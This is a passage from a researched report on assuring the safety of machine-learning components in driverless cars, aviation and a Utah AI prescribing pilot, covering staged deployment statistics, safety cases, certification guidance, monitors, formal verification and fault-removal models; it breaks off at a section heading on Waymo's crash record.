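A past record gives a developer practically no help in predicting safety over a distance 100 times longer, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example of the 1,000-hour test. Over a distance five times longer (k = 5), the record adds a few percentage points of confidence. It adds a lot only when the next step is short. For example, a developer who believes the system has just a 50 per cent chance of being free of dangerous faults can still be 95 per cent confident that it will safely drive another fifth of the distance already covered.

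In the model, only a faulty system can have a mishap, so the chance that one ever happens is at most 1 − P, however long the system runs. Expanding slowly means that fewer vehicles are in service when the first mishap happens, and the operator can stop them before a second. It does not reduce the chance of a first mishap, because a fault that survives the early stages will still cause one eventually.

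### Why open roads are harder

Bishop and colleagues think the method works best for vehicles that do well-understood jobs in protected places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory, a heavy truck in an open-pit mine or a driverless metro train. It could probably provide assurance for the whole life of these vehicles. For cars sold to millions of people for use on any public road, they recommend it only for the early period of operation.

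The main obstacle is P. A simple safety monitor, such as a laser scanner that triggers the brakes, could plausibly be free of dangerous faults in a mine. On a public road, dangerous situations are often too complicated for a simple device to recognize, and a car that brakes at every doubtful moment would take too long to get anywhere. Strigini (2021) adds that a monitor's benefit depends on which hazardous states the main system gets the car into, so a figure measured on one car can't be applied to others.

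For early road tests, Bishop and colleagues treat a very low accident rate as practically zero over a short distance. Suppose simulation, laboratory tests and driving on closed tracks give 80 per cent confidence that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. If the regulator wants a 90 per cent chance of no accidents, k is 3, so the fleet can next drive up to three times as much as it has already driven without an accident. If one test car drives 10,000 kilometres in the first month, three cars can drive for another month. If nine cars run in the third month, the fleet will have completed 13 vehicle-months, which allow another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars.

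The approximation holds for about the first million kilometres, over which a car with the claimed accident rate would have a 1 per cent chance of an accident. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving 2.5 million miles a day would cover that distance in six hours.

After that, the formula has to include the claimed accident rate, which makes its predictions too pessimistic. A developer who could at first claim only that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trips would still have to predict failures at that rate after a billion failure-free trips. To predict a lower rate, the developer has to strengthen the original claim with other evidence, such as more extensive simulation or proofs of particular safety properties. Bishop and colleagues leave open how well this would work.

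The record counts only while the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, as under the proven in use route. Bishop and colleagues expect conditions to stay the same in mines and factories, where operators avoid changing critical systems, but for road cars only between upgrades. Even without upgrades, a record from summer is weak evidence about driving in winter, and a single test car cannot cover every region where the fleet will later drive.

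Finally, the method has no way to deal with mishaps. If P is the probability that no fault exists, a single mishap caused by the design reduces it to zero. This is sensible in the first weeks, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres should cast doubt on a promised rate of one in 100 million. But a car that exactly meets that rate still has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident in its first 10 million kilometres and an even chance by about 70 million. When the accident comes, the method cannot distinguish a good car that was unlucky from a bad one that had been lucky until then. Bishop and colleagues also think that repairing a learned component after a failure might only make the failure rate go up and down, without lasting improvement.

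### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for many years, thinks that most forms of bootstrapping put other people on the road at undue risk. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he rejects expansion based on test miles alone or on "probably perfect" arguments, which start from a probability that the system has no dangerous fault, as the model of Bishop and colleagues does. He sees the same problem in phased releases, where a company installs an update in a few cars before sending it to all of them.

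Test miles are weak evidence of safety partly because so many are needed. In a presentation to transport officials in San Francisco, Koopman (2023) compared an industry boast of 5 million test miles with the more than 100 million needed to prove that a car saves lives. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have a 58 per cent chance of driving 5 million miles without killing anyone. Phased releases provide even less evidence. If 100 cars each drive 250 miles a day for a week with an update, they cover 175,000 miles. An update that made the cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would have only about a 2 per cent chance of causing a death over that distance.

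Bootstrapping by miles is even weaker when a human driver supervises the first stage, because the driver may have prevented the crashes that the company wants to count. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that participants in the Dagstuhl seminar had seen companies bootstrap this way. The company drives a certain distance with a safety driver and no crashes, takes that as evidence about future driving, adds some miles without the driver, and extrapolates again. The participants disagreed about the ethics. Some thought a company could not sell the car before demonstrating that it works without a driver. Others regarded such demonstrations as marketing and wanted a safety driver in the car for as long as the company was building confidence.

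The doubt in a "probably perfect" argument is explicit, but other road users still bear the consequences. In the open-road example above, the regulator starts with a 20 per cent doubt about the car's accident rate. If that doubt is justified, pedestrians who never agreed to the test may be hurt. Koopman also lists the idea that a future reduction in risk justifies taking chances now among the industry's overstated claims, and recommends a "do no harm" strategy for deployment.

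Bishop and colleagues could reply that their method keeps the risk within a chosen limit, while a company that simply counts miles may not know what risk it is taking. They could add that P is supposed to come from design, verification and testing, so a developer who has done little of this work cannot justify a high value. They describe their method as a mathematical form of the gradual safety argument that Koopman advocates, and they thank Koopman for comments on earlier drafts. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much doubt is tolerable on a public street. Their formula leaves that choice to the decision maker, so a regulator could accept a P of 0.8, and Koopman's objection is strongest against such a choice.

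### Expanding on the safety case

Koopman instead proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, where the developer writes the full case before the first stage and then uses operation to check its individual claims. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) develops the idea for self-driving cars. Slides by Koopman (2021) list engineering rigour, validation, feedback and safety culture as the grounds for trusting such a car.

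The feedback comes from safety performance indicators, which are measurements in service that each test whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. Koopman's examples include:

- how often the car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian
- how much time it spends too close to the car in front
- how often the detector misses something or raises a false alarm
- how often several sensors fail together
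- how many defects turn up in design work, maintenance and inspections.

Some of these measure the car's driving, others its components or the organization behind it. Unlike accident figures, they can all reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

A fleet might pass 20,000 people near its path in a few days. If the pedestrian detector reports 99.9 per cent of people in time, as claimed, it should fail to report about 20 of them in time. If the recordings show 60 such failures, the claim is almost certainly false, even if the cars stopped in time for everyone. Learning this from deaths could take many millions of miles of driving. Someone must still find the people the detector missed, for instance by comparing its reports with laser scanner data and later images of the same scene. If the scanner misses the same people, the measured failure rate will be too low.

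A safety case can also allow for a certain number of bad events, so a single one need not refute it. Koopman recommends checking the whole fleet's history to see whether an incident is one the safety case allowed for or part of a trend. Suppose the safety case allows for one incident per 100 million miles. An incident after 80 million miles would be no surprise, but one within the first million would have only a 1 per cent chance of happening if the claim were true, so the developer should suspect that the claim is wrong. This response is more useful to the developer than losing all confidence, as happens in the confidence horizon model.

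UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the same approach. As Bishop and colleagues describe it, the developer updates the safety case with feedback from actual operation.

The Dagstuhl participants discussed combining this approach with Bayesian statistics. They would treat the claims of a strong safety case as the prior and update them by monitoring the vehicles in every phase of deployment. In the "black box" version, the monitors record only unwanted events at the level of the whole vehicle, from system failures to collisions, and each period of operation raises or lowers the probability that the top claim is true. Bishop and colleagues' method could do this calculation. In the "white box" version, the developer also updates the smaller claims, for example when a component fails more often than expected or an assumption proves false. Koopman helped organize the seminar, so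 the proposal is not entirely independent support for Koopman's view, although the report does not attribute ideas to individuals.

The white-box version uses far more of the available data, but it is harder to calculate. The participants had to assume that the structure of the safety case stays fixed and that every important claim has a measurable indicator. They did not know how to allow for correlations between the indicators, or how to combine confidence in many small claims into confidence in the top one. Most of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed distrusted such combined figures anyway. Researchers also disagree about whether a safety case should be a structure that software can evaluate automatically, which would help with frequent updates, or mainly a document in which people explain their reasoning to each other.

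In staged deployment, the lack of a combined figure matters less when results are bad. If an indicator shows that a claim is false, the operator can go back a stage or narrow the operating domain without calculating anything. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, drafted for San Francisco, would similarly let officials return a driverless fleet to an earlier stage. Good results are harder to use because, even when every indicator looks fine, somebody still has to judge whether that is enough to double the fleet.

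### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah began a staged pilot of a medical AI system in October 2026. The start-up Nolla Health offers an app that prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their face and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight medicines that people apply to the skin, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Human review loosens in three stages:

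1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews every prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
3. After 500 patients, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month.

A pilot's move to the next stage depends on performance as well as the number of patients. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that two physicians review each prescription independently in the first stage. Before a pilot can move on, the software must agree with the physicians in at least 95 per cent of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a fixed rule that makes it refuse a patient or hand the case to a person, for example if the patient is pregnant or has severe acne. A pilot that misses a benchmark stays in its current stage. A severe adverse event pauses automatic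 prescribing and brings back full physician review.

The pilot also followed a modest demonstration of safety. Clinicians outside the office and members of the state medical board's working group on AI reviewed the proposal. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports more than 96 per cent agreement with doctors in the company's internal tests. The state stresses that taking part does not mean the product is approved, so the pilot is a way to gather evidence, not a certification.

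In the first stage, a physician reviews the software's prescriptions, which produces better evidence than a test drive with a safety driver. When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. The software's choice stays on record even if the physician corrects it, so the error is counted although the patient never receives the wrong medicine. However, a physician who sees the software's recommendation before forming an opinion may agree with it too readily.

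### What 100 or 500 patients can show

The table gives the chance of seeing a problem at least once among the first 100 or 500 patients, assuming that reviewers recognize it.

| Share of patients affected | Chance of a case in the first 100 | Chance of a case in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

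The first 100 patients can therefore reveal a large mismatch between the company's tests and real use, such as software that fails on the photographs people take at home, but they reveal little about rare harm. By the 3/p rule, 100 patients without a serious error show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3 per cent of patients would suffer one. With 500 error-free patients, that limit falls to 0.6 per cent. If the 10,000 earlier cases resemble real patients, they are much stronger evidence about rare errors than the whole supervised part of the pilot.

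The confidence horizon gives a similar answer. Moving to the second stage after 100 patients means relying on that record for another 400 patients, so k is 4. To be 95 per cent confident that those 400 will also go without a serious error, the state would have to be about 91 per cent sure from the start that the software had no fault capable of causing one.

With only 100 cases, software can also pass or fail the 95 per cent benchmark by chance. Software that really agrees with physicians 90 per cent of the time has a 6 per cent chance of scoring 95 or better. Software that agrees 96 per cent of the time, as Nolla's did in its tests, has a 21 per cent chance of falling short. The state office refers to benchmarks across "hundreds of cases", which would reduce both errors. For another Utah pilot, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce lists a required agreement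 above 98 per cent for the first 250 requests and above 99 per cent for the next 1,000. Software with a true agreement of 97 per cent would have about one chance in eight of passing the first test and almost none of passing the second.

Agreement is only loosely related to safety. Two physicians might prefer different creams for the same patient without either being wrong, but a single missed pregnancy could be serious. The hard stops address such cases, but only patients who should trigger one provide evidence of whether they work. If the first 500 patients include 20 who should trigger a hard stop and the software catches them all, it could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such cases.

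Utah has already had to decide which cases count towards which permission. In an earlier pilot, software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the software recommended in the first five months, but notes that the sample was small. The whole pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state has since changed the agreement to require 250 for each group of medicines. Under the old rule, a good record with common blood pressure tablets could have helped the pilot advance for medicines the software had hardly ever handled. Bishop and colleagues warn of the same mistake with summer and winter driving.

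A bound of 0.6 per cent may be good enough for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay. The state office says it is less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. The same stages would be far too short for a drug that could kill, because the pilot would need about 30,000 patients without a serious reaction to show that such reactions affect fewer than one patient in 10,000.

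Critics are more concerned about the last stage. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that several pilots of this kind replace continuous human review with occasional review. The reduction also comes as the number of patients grows. Suppose the app serves 1,000 patients a month, and one of them each month gets a prescription that could cause serious harm. A 10 per cent sample has a one in ten chance of including that patient, so physicians would take ten months on average to find the first such case. The state requires a full review of any reported adverse event, which should shorten the delay for harms that patients notice, such as peeling skin. But a patient may never learn that the software overlooked a reason not to prescribe the cream.

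## Whether a learned component can be shown safe before use

Even a cautious staged deployment needs some evidence of safety before its first stage, and engineers have to produce that evidence for a learned component without a complete specification to test against. One of the best-known methods for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applied it to a pedestrian detector.

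### From a hazard to a safety argument

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a warning system for taxiing aircraft that illustrates the method. A neural network looks for No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. If it finds one, the system warns the pilots that they are approaching a restricted area. The pilots have to watch for the signs anyway, so the system only adds a layer of protection.

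AMLAS has six stages, which for this system would look roughly like this:

1. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings and decide what the learned component has to contribute to safety. The main hazard is an aircraft rolling onto a taxiway or road where it must not go. The component's contribution is to confirm a sign early enough for the pilots to stop.
2. They turn this into requirements for the model. Performance requirements say, for example, in what share of images the network must find the sign. Robustness requirements list the conditions in which it must do so, such as rain, low sun or a dirty lens. People who know airports then check that a network meeting these requirements would really prevent the hazard.
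3. They write requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images show signs from the height of an aircraft's camera. Complete data cover every kind of light, weather and distance in the operating domain. Accurate data have the boxes around the signs in the right place, and balanced data include enough signs at night. The engineers then collect separate sets for training, for their own tests and for the final verification.
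4. They train several models, compare them on their own test set, and record why they chose one.
5. They verify the chosen model on data that its developers have never seen, checking each requirement from the second stage.
6. They install the model in the system and test the whole, including what happens when the network is wrong or the aircraft leaves the operating domain.

At each stage, the engineers also write part of the safety argument, using an AMLAS template. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment. The supporting claims are that the model requirements capture the safety requirements, that the data are good enough, that the model meets its requirements on unseen data, and that it still meets them once installed. If the verification fails, the engineers go back to an earlier stage, often to collect more data.

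AMLAS contains no thresholds, so engineers must decide how many signs the network may miss and justify the figure. Pai finds that earlier work on safety cases for machine learning treats linking the model's error rate to the system's safety target as a key goal, but doesn't show how to do it.

### How a failure target becomes an error rate

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, calculates how often the network may miss a No Entry sign. A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are still watching, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier analysis of the same system allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight of this allowance to signs the network misses. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

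The network has several chances to find each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the network has to recognize a sign from 85 metres away. If the pilots take three seconds to react and then brake at 6 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop, 46 before braking and 20 during it. It covers the remaining 19 metres in about 1.2 seconds, in which time the network gets 12 images. The system issues a warning if the network finds the sign in at least six of them.

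The warning therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses with probability m in each image, and the misses are independent, the chance of this is

P = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires m to be at most 0.1, which gives P ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵. A target of one missed sign in 5,000 has become a requirement to find the sign in nine images out of ten, which is well within the ability of ordinary neural networks.

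The engineers can also change the threshold. If the system required the sign to be detected in seven images, the network would have to miss fewer than 9 per cent. If five were enough, it could miss between 17 and 18 per cent, but the system would probably give more false warnings. Pai's calculation leaves out false warnings, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic.

Pai also calculates how many test images the engineers need. The measured miss rate should be within 0.012 of the true one, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a larger error. A general statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then requires

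ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400

independent images from a representative sample. This bound holds for any distribution, so it is pessimistic. A normal approximation would need only about 6,800 images.

The result assumes that the network's misses are independent and that the test images represent the conditions in which aircraft will taxi. The first assumption is false, because 12 images of the same sign taken within about a second are nearly identical. The table shows how clustered misses would affect a network that meets or nearly meets the 10 per cent requirement.

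| Pattern of misses | Average miss rate per image | Chance of missing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% everywhere | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| As above, but the network never recognizes one sign in 1,000 | 10.1% | about 1 in 950 |
| As above, but in 1% of approaches, such as those in heavy rain at night, it misses half the images | 10.4% | about 1 in 250 |
| All 12 images succeed or fail together | 10% | 1 in 10 |

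The average miss rate is below 12.4 per cent in every row, but only the first row meets the target of one missed sign in 5,000. In the third row, one approach in 100 is enough to make the system miss signs about 20 times as often as the target allows. If the test set contained no images from rainy nights, the engineers would not know about this problem.

Pai agrees that the images are not independent, but assumes independence only to set the requirements. Engineers have to verify the system on real sequences of images. This division makes sense, but it means a good score on single images does not show that the system meets its safety target. Showing this directly is feasible for a minor failure. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign, and repeated approaches to the same few signs would not count as separate.

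The formula would set an implausibly lax requirement for a catastrophic failure. If missing a sign could destroy the aircraft and the target were one in a billion, a miss rate of 2 per cent per image would satisfy the formula. Almost all of the calculated reliability would come from multiplying the probabilities of misses as if they were independent, the same mistake Downer describes for aircraft engines and flocks of birds.

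### What aviation and car guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on "learning assurance", which means systematically finding and correcting errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements and performs well on new inputs. The usual measure of test thoroughness, the share of the code that the tests run, is useless here. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can run all of a neural network's code.

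EASA instead expects developers to:

- measure the model on independent data that reflect real operation
- put a number on how far its performance may drop on new inputs
- trace each version of the model back to its data and training run
- show that moving the model to the aircraft's own computer has not changed its behaviour
- explain its outputs, both to engineers and to the people who use it.

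At first, EASA will accept only models trained on labelled examples before use, and it will accept none in level A or B software, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

EASA's concept papers give guidance while binding rules are in preparation. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June, which adds advanced automation, where a human may not be present, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) dates its first proposed rules to 10 November 2025. They would set general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in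 March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. It also reported that a second proposal would apply the rules to particular areas of aviation.

Industry is meanwhile writing a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. It adds steps for machine learning between the existing standards for aircraft systems and for software. The committee writing it, which includes regulators, drew on AMLAS. The first version will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE plans the supporting information for mid-2027.

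The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. It is also concerned that the joint standard focuses on the development process rather than the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for the model and then prove that the model meets them. These requirements could include the model's expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

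In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) take this idea further. Two of them worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft. They argue that a certifier needs only the finished model and a protected set of test data, much as engineers test hardware without asking how every part was made. But the table of clustered misses shows the weakness of relying on a test set alone. If the test set has no data from rainy nights, records of how the developers collected the training data might be the only sign that something is missing. A certifier probably needs both kinds of evidence.

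In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in cars. According to slides by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, the document says that nobody can yet write requirements detailed enough to guarantee an acceptably low risk from AI. It therefore offers principles for building a safety argument for each project. This is more flexible than a list of measures, but it leaves much of the judgement to the carmaker and its assessor.

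ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI and functional safety across industries. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a developer could claim to meet. It uses the same three classes of AI as the draft third edition of IEC 61508. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, along with guidance and worked examples.

### A conventional monitor around the learned part

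Developers can reduce what they have to prove about a model by surrounding it with conventional software. The model proposes an action, and a simpler program, which engineers can verify in the usual way, blocks the action or switches to a backup if the action would be dangerous.

Durand and colleagues use this arrangement for a system that lands an aircraft using a camera. In their illustrative hazard analysis, a wrong pitch angle can be tolerated at most once in a billion approaches, but a failure to detect the runway can be tolerated once in 10,000. The runway detector is a small part of the system and does not operate the controls. Conventional subsystems monitor it and limit what it can do.

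Using a monitor to catch a detector's errors can reduce the testing the detector needs. Suppose a dangerous landing error is allowed at most once in 10 million approaches, and the monitor catches all but one in 1,000 of the detector's errors. The detector can then be wrong once in 10,000 approaches, which engineers could demonstrate with about 30,000 test approaches instead of 30 million. This calculation is valid only if the monitor and the detector do not tend to fail in the same situations.

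The monitor needs an independent way to check whether the detector is wrong. For the landing system, it could compare the runway in the camera image with the runway's surveyed position and break off the landing if they disagree. But then the aircraft could land only at surveyed runways and with a working navigation signal. If the company wanted a camera so that the aircraft could land without these, the monitor would remove that benefit. In general, a conventional monitor is easiest to build where a conventional system could already do much of the job.

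A driverless car may have to drive more slowly for the same reason. Suppose the pedestrian detector works up to 60 metres ahead, but the laser scanner that backs it up is reliable only up to 20 metres. With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car that relies on the detector could drive at 86 km/h and still stop in time. If it must be able to stop for anything that only the scanner finds, its limit is 46 km/h.

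Monitors also intervene when nothing is wrong. If the landing monitor rejects 1 per cent of good approaches, those aircraft have to start their approach again, which uses more fuel and brings some risk of its own. Engineers can make the monitor more tolerant, but it will then miss more real errors.

A less drastic option is to make the system more cautious as the model's confidence falls. In the National Academies study, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down and moves closer until it can, or turns up its headlights at night. It also keeps a very wide distance from any unfamiliar object that looks able to move. This restricts the car less than a fixed speed limit, but it works only if the model's confidence is accurate, so that predictions made with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 per cent of the time. Engineers can check this on test data, but the result holds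 only as long as real conditions resemble those data.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not let a learned component have a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. Adding a monitor around the component may make the system safer, but the developer still has to do all the work the component's level requires.

### What formal verification can establish

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing. For example, an engineer might specify that a network must still find the No Entry sign in a particular image as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A program then tries to prove that this holds for every permitted change, even if there are too many to test, or to find a change for which it fails. Sometimes the program runs out of time before it can do either.

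Verification quickly becomes harder as the network grows. Many networks consist of units that pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But n units that could each be in either state have up to 2ⁿ combinations, about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100. Verification programs avoid most of this work by calculating bounds on each unit's output, and examine the two states separately only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

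The method works well for small networks with a clear task. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Engineers could therefore state in physical terms what the network must do, for example that it must not recommend a turn when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

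Image recognition lacks both advantages. The National Academies committee judged that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use. Its evidence comes from research and a competition in 2022 and 2023, when researchers compared their verification programs mostly on networks for very small images. The programs may have improved since, but in September 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues still listed formal methods for neural networks among the emerging techniques that regulators were exploring to show compliance.

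The main problem is to state the right property to prove, and faster programs would not solve it. A proof about small pixel changes covers deliberate attacks of that size and some sensor noise, but it holds only for one image. Even a proof for each of 10,000 test images would not cover a new image of a sign. Rain, fog and dusk change an image in ways that nobody can describe as a limit on each pixel. Researchers have trained other models to imitate such changes and then verified the detector against the imitations. The committee considers this approach promising, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the imitations are.

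Formal verification can show that a large network tolerates certain precisely defined changes, if the search finishes. It can't show that the network finds No Entry signs, because they are as hard to specify in pixels as pedestrians are. It is more useful for the conventional monitor or a small learned controller, where engineers can write down what the component must do.

Durand and colleagues considered proof too slow for large networks and used statistics instead. Their program tests the model without examining its internals. It looks for the conditions in which the model is likely to fail and concentrates the simulated tests there, then uses the results to estimate a failure probability for the whole operating domain. The estimate can cover rain and dusk, but it depends on how realistic the simulator is and how often the engineers expect each condition to occur.

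### Finding 3-8 and the first low-criticality uses

In Finding 3-8, the National Academies committee concludes that today's learned components do not yet meet "safety-critical standards". The statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that they will work equally well in every condition they encounter. The rainy nights in the table are an example of both problems.

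Regulators have begun to accept learned components where a failure would do little harm. Collins Aerospace has developed a function that recommends the best cruising altitude to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is rated level D, a low criticality level, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance with its rules.

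This agreement covers the method of approval, which comes before approval of a product. The account also comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works. In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues forecast the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The aviation journalist Thierry Dubois, in *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, forecast that runway overrun warnings might be approved first, followed by traffic detection.

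Finding 3-8 and the Collins agreement are compatible, because "safety-critical standards" cover a wide range of demands. At level D, a component may be wrong fairly often. The No Entry network can miss one image in ten and still do its job, as long as its misses don't cluster too much. Engineers can also check the altitude network's advice against that of the algorithm it replaces. The finding is therefore too sweeping for functions like these, but it is well supported for perception at levels A and B, where EASA accepts no learned components at first and the industry committee has no agreed guidance.

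To close the gap, the committee wants developers to divide the operating domain into scenarios and verify the accuracy in each one, with stricter limits where an error would do more harm. This would reveal errors concentrated on rainy nights, but it takes far more data. If engineers divided taxiing into 200 scenarios and wanted to show a rate of one missed sign in 5,000 in each, they would need 15,000 approaches without a miss per scenario, or 3 million in total. They could accept a higher rate in rare scenarios, but would then have to justify their estimates of how rare those scenarios are. The list of scenarios could also be incomplete, and according to Finding 3-7, no one can fully check that before the system is in use.

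The FAA plans to start with functions like the altitude adviser and move to more critical ones as confidence grows. Regulators can learn from level D functions how to judge training data and test results, but this experience provides much less evidence about how reliable a pedestrian or runway detector is. An altitude adviser does not have to recognize anything in an image, and its mistakes rarely matter enough for anyone to investigate them.

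## Whether failures in service teach what is needed in time

Learning from failures works fastest when a few faults cause most of the crashes. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars crashes once per million miles, always because of the same fault. After the first crash, engineers find and fix the fault, and the crashes stop. Now suppose instead that a thousand different faults each cause one crash per billion miles. The fleet still crashes once per million miles, but fixing the fault behind the first crash lowers that rate by only 0.1 per cent.

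### How quickly fixes lower the crash rate

A fault that causes λ crashes per mile has a probability of exp(−λt) of causing none in the first t miles. Suppose engineers fix every fault after its first crash and never introduce a new one. With a thousand faults of 10⁻⁹ per mile each, the expected crash rate after t miles is

1,000 × 10⁻⁹ × exp(−10⁻⁹t).

After a billion miles, about 632 crashes have each led to a fix, but the cars still crash once every 2.7 million miles. Reaching one crash per 100 million miles takes 4.6 billion miles and 990 crashes in total. The table gives figures for other numbers of faults, always starting from one crash per million miles.

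| Number of equally common faults | Effect of one fix on the crash rate | Miles per crash after a billion miles | Crashes before the rate falls to one per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100% | no more crashes | 1 |
| 100 | −1% | almost certainly no more crashes | 99 |
| 1,000 | −0.1% | 2.7 million | 990 |
| 100,000 | −0.001% | 1.01 million | 99,000 |

The rows for 100 and 100,000 faults follow an example by Koopman (2018). If there are 100 kinds of dangerous surprise on the road, a billion miles of testing will reveal each about ten times. If there are 100,000, the same testing will reveal only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those will make practically no difference. Koopman suspects that real roads have such a "heavy tail" of rare events. The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety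 simply by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

Nobody has measured the tail of rare failures for driverless cars, but conventional software does contain many rare faults. Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of faults cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses this figure to show that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Adams could estimate fault rates because IBM charged customers by machine usage and therefore knew how long the software had run. Most collections of fault reports lack any measure of use, as Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*

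Engineers seldom know how common the remaining faults are, but they can calculate a worst case. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes the method, which comes from Bishop. After t miles, a fault with rate λ contributes λ exp(−λt) to the expected crash rate. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, because engineers have probably found any fault much more common than that, and a much rarer one causes few crashes. The maximum is 1/(et), where e ≈ 2.718, so N faults together cause at most

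N/(et)

crashes per mile. People who trust experience can take some comfort from this, since it puts a limit on the crash rate that keeps falling as the fleet drives. But the limit falls only in proportion to the distance. A car that started with 1,000 faults would have to drive 37 billion miles before the formula guaranteed less than one crash per 100 million miles. If engineers need to see three crashes before they can identify a cause, the limit is three times as high.

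Large systems often come close to this worst case, according to Brady, Anderson and Ball in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, because they contain faults of every degree of rarity, so some are always near the most damaging rate. The IBM data fit this pattern. Brady and colleagues also observe that in commercial software development, a team of testers soon reaches the point of diminishing returns, but important bugs often turn up quickly when someone else starts testing the same program. Driving in a new city or on a freeway for the first time may have the same effect for a driverless car. The worst-case formula does not cover such changes, because it assumes that the conditions of use stay the same.

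Defenders of learning from experience can also object that the formula treats every fault as separate, while one good fix may remove many rare faults. After a near miss with a road worker holding a stop sign, for example, engineers can collect pictures of many workers with signs, flags and lamps. Koopman agrees in the post that it helps to generalize from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. Aviation's long-run record suggests that people can keep lowering an already low accident rate this way, at least for designs that change slowly.

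### Waymo's crash record

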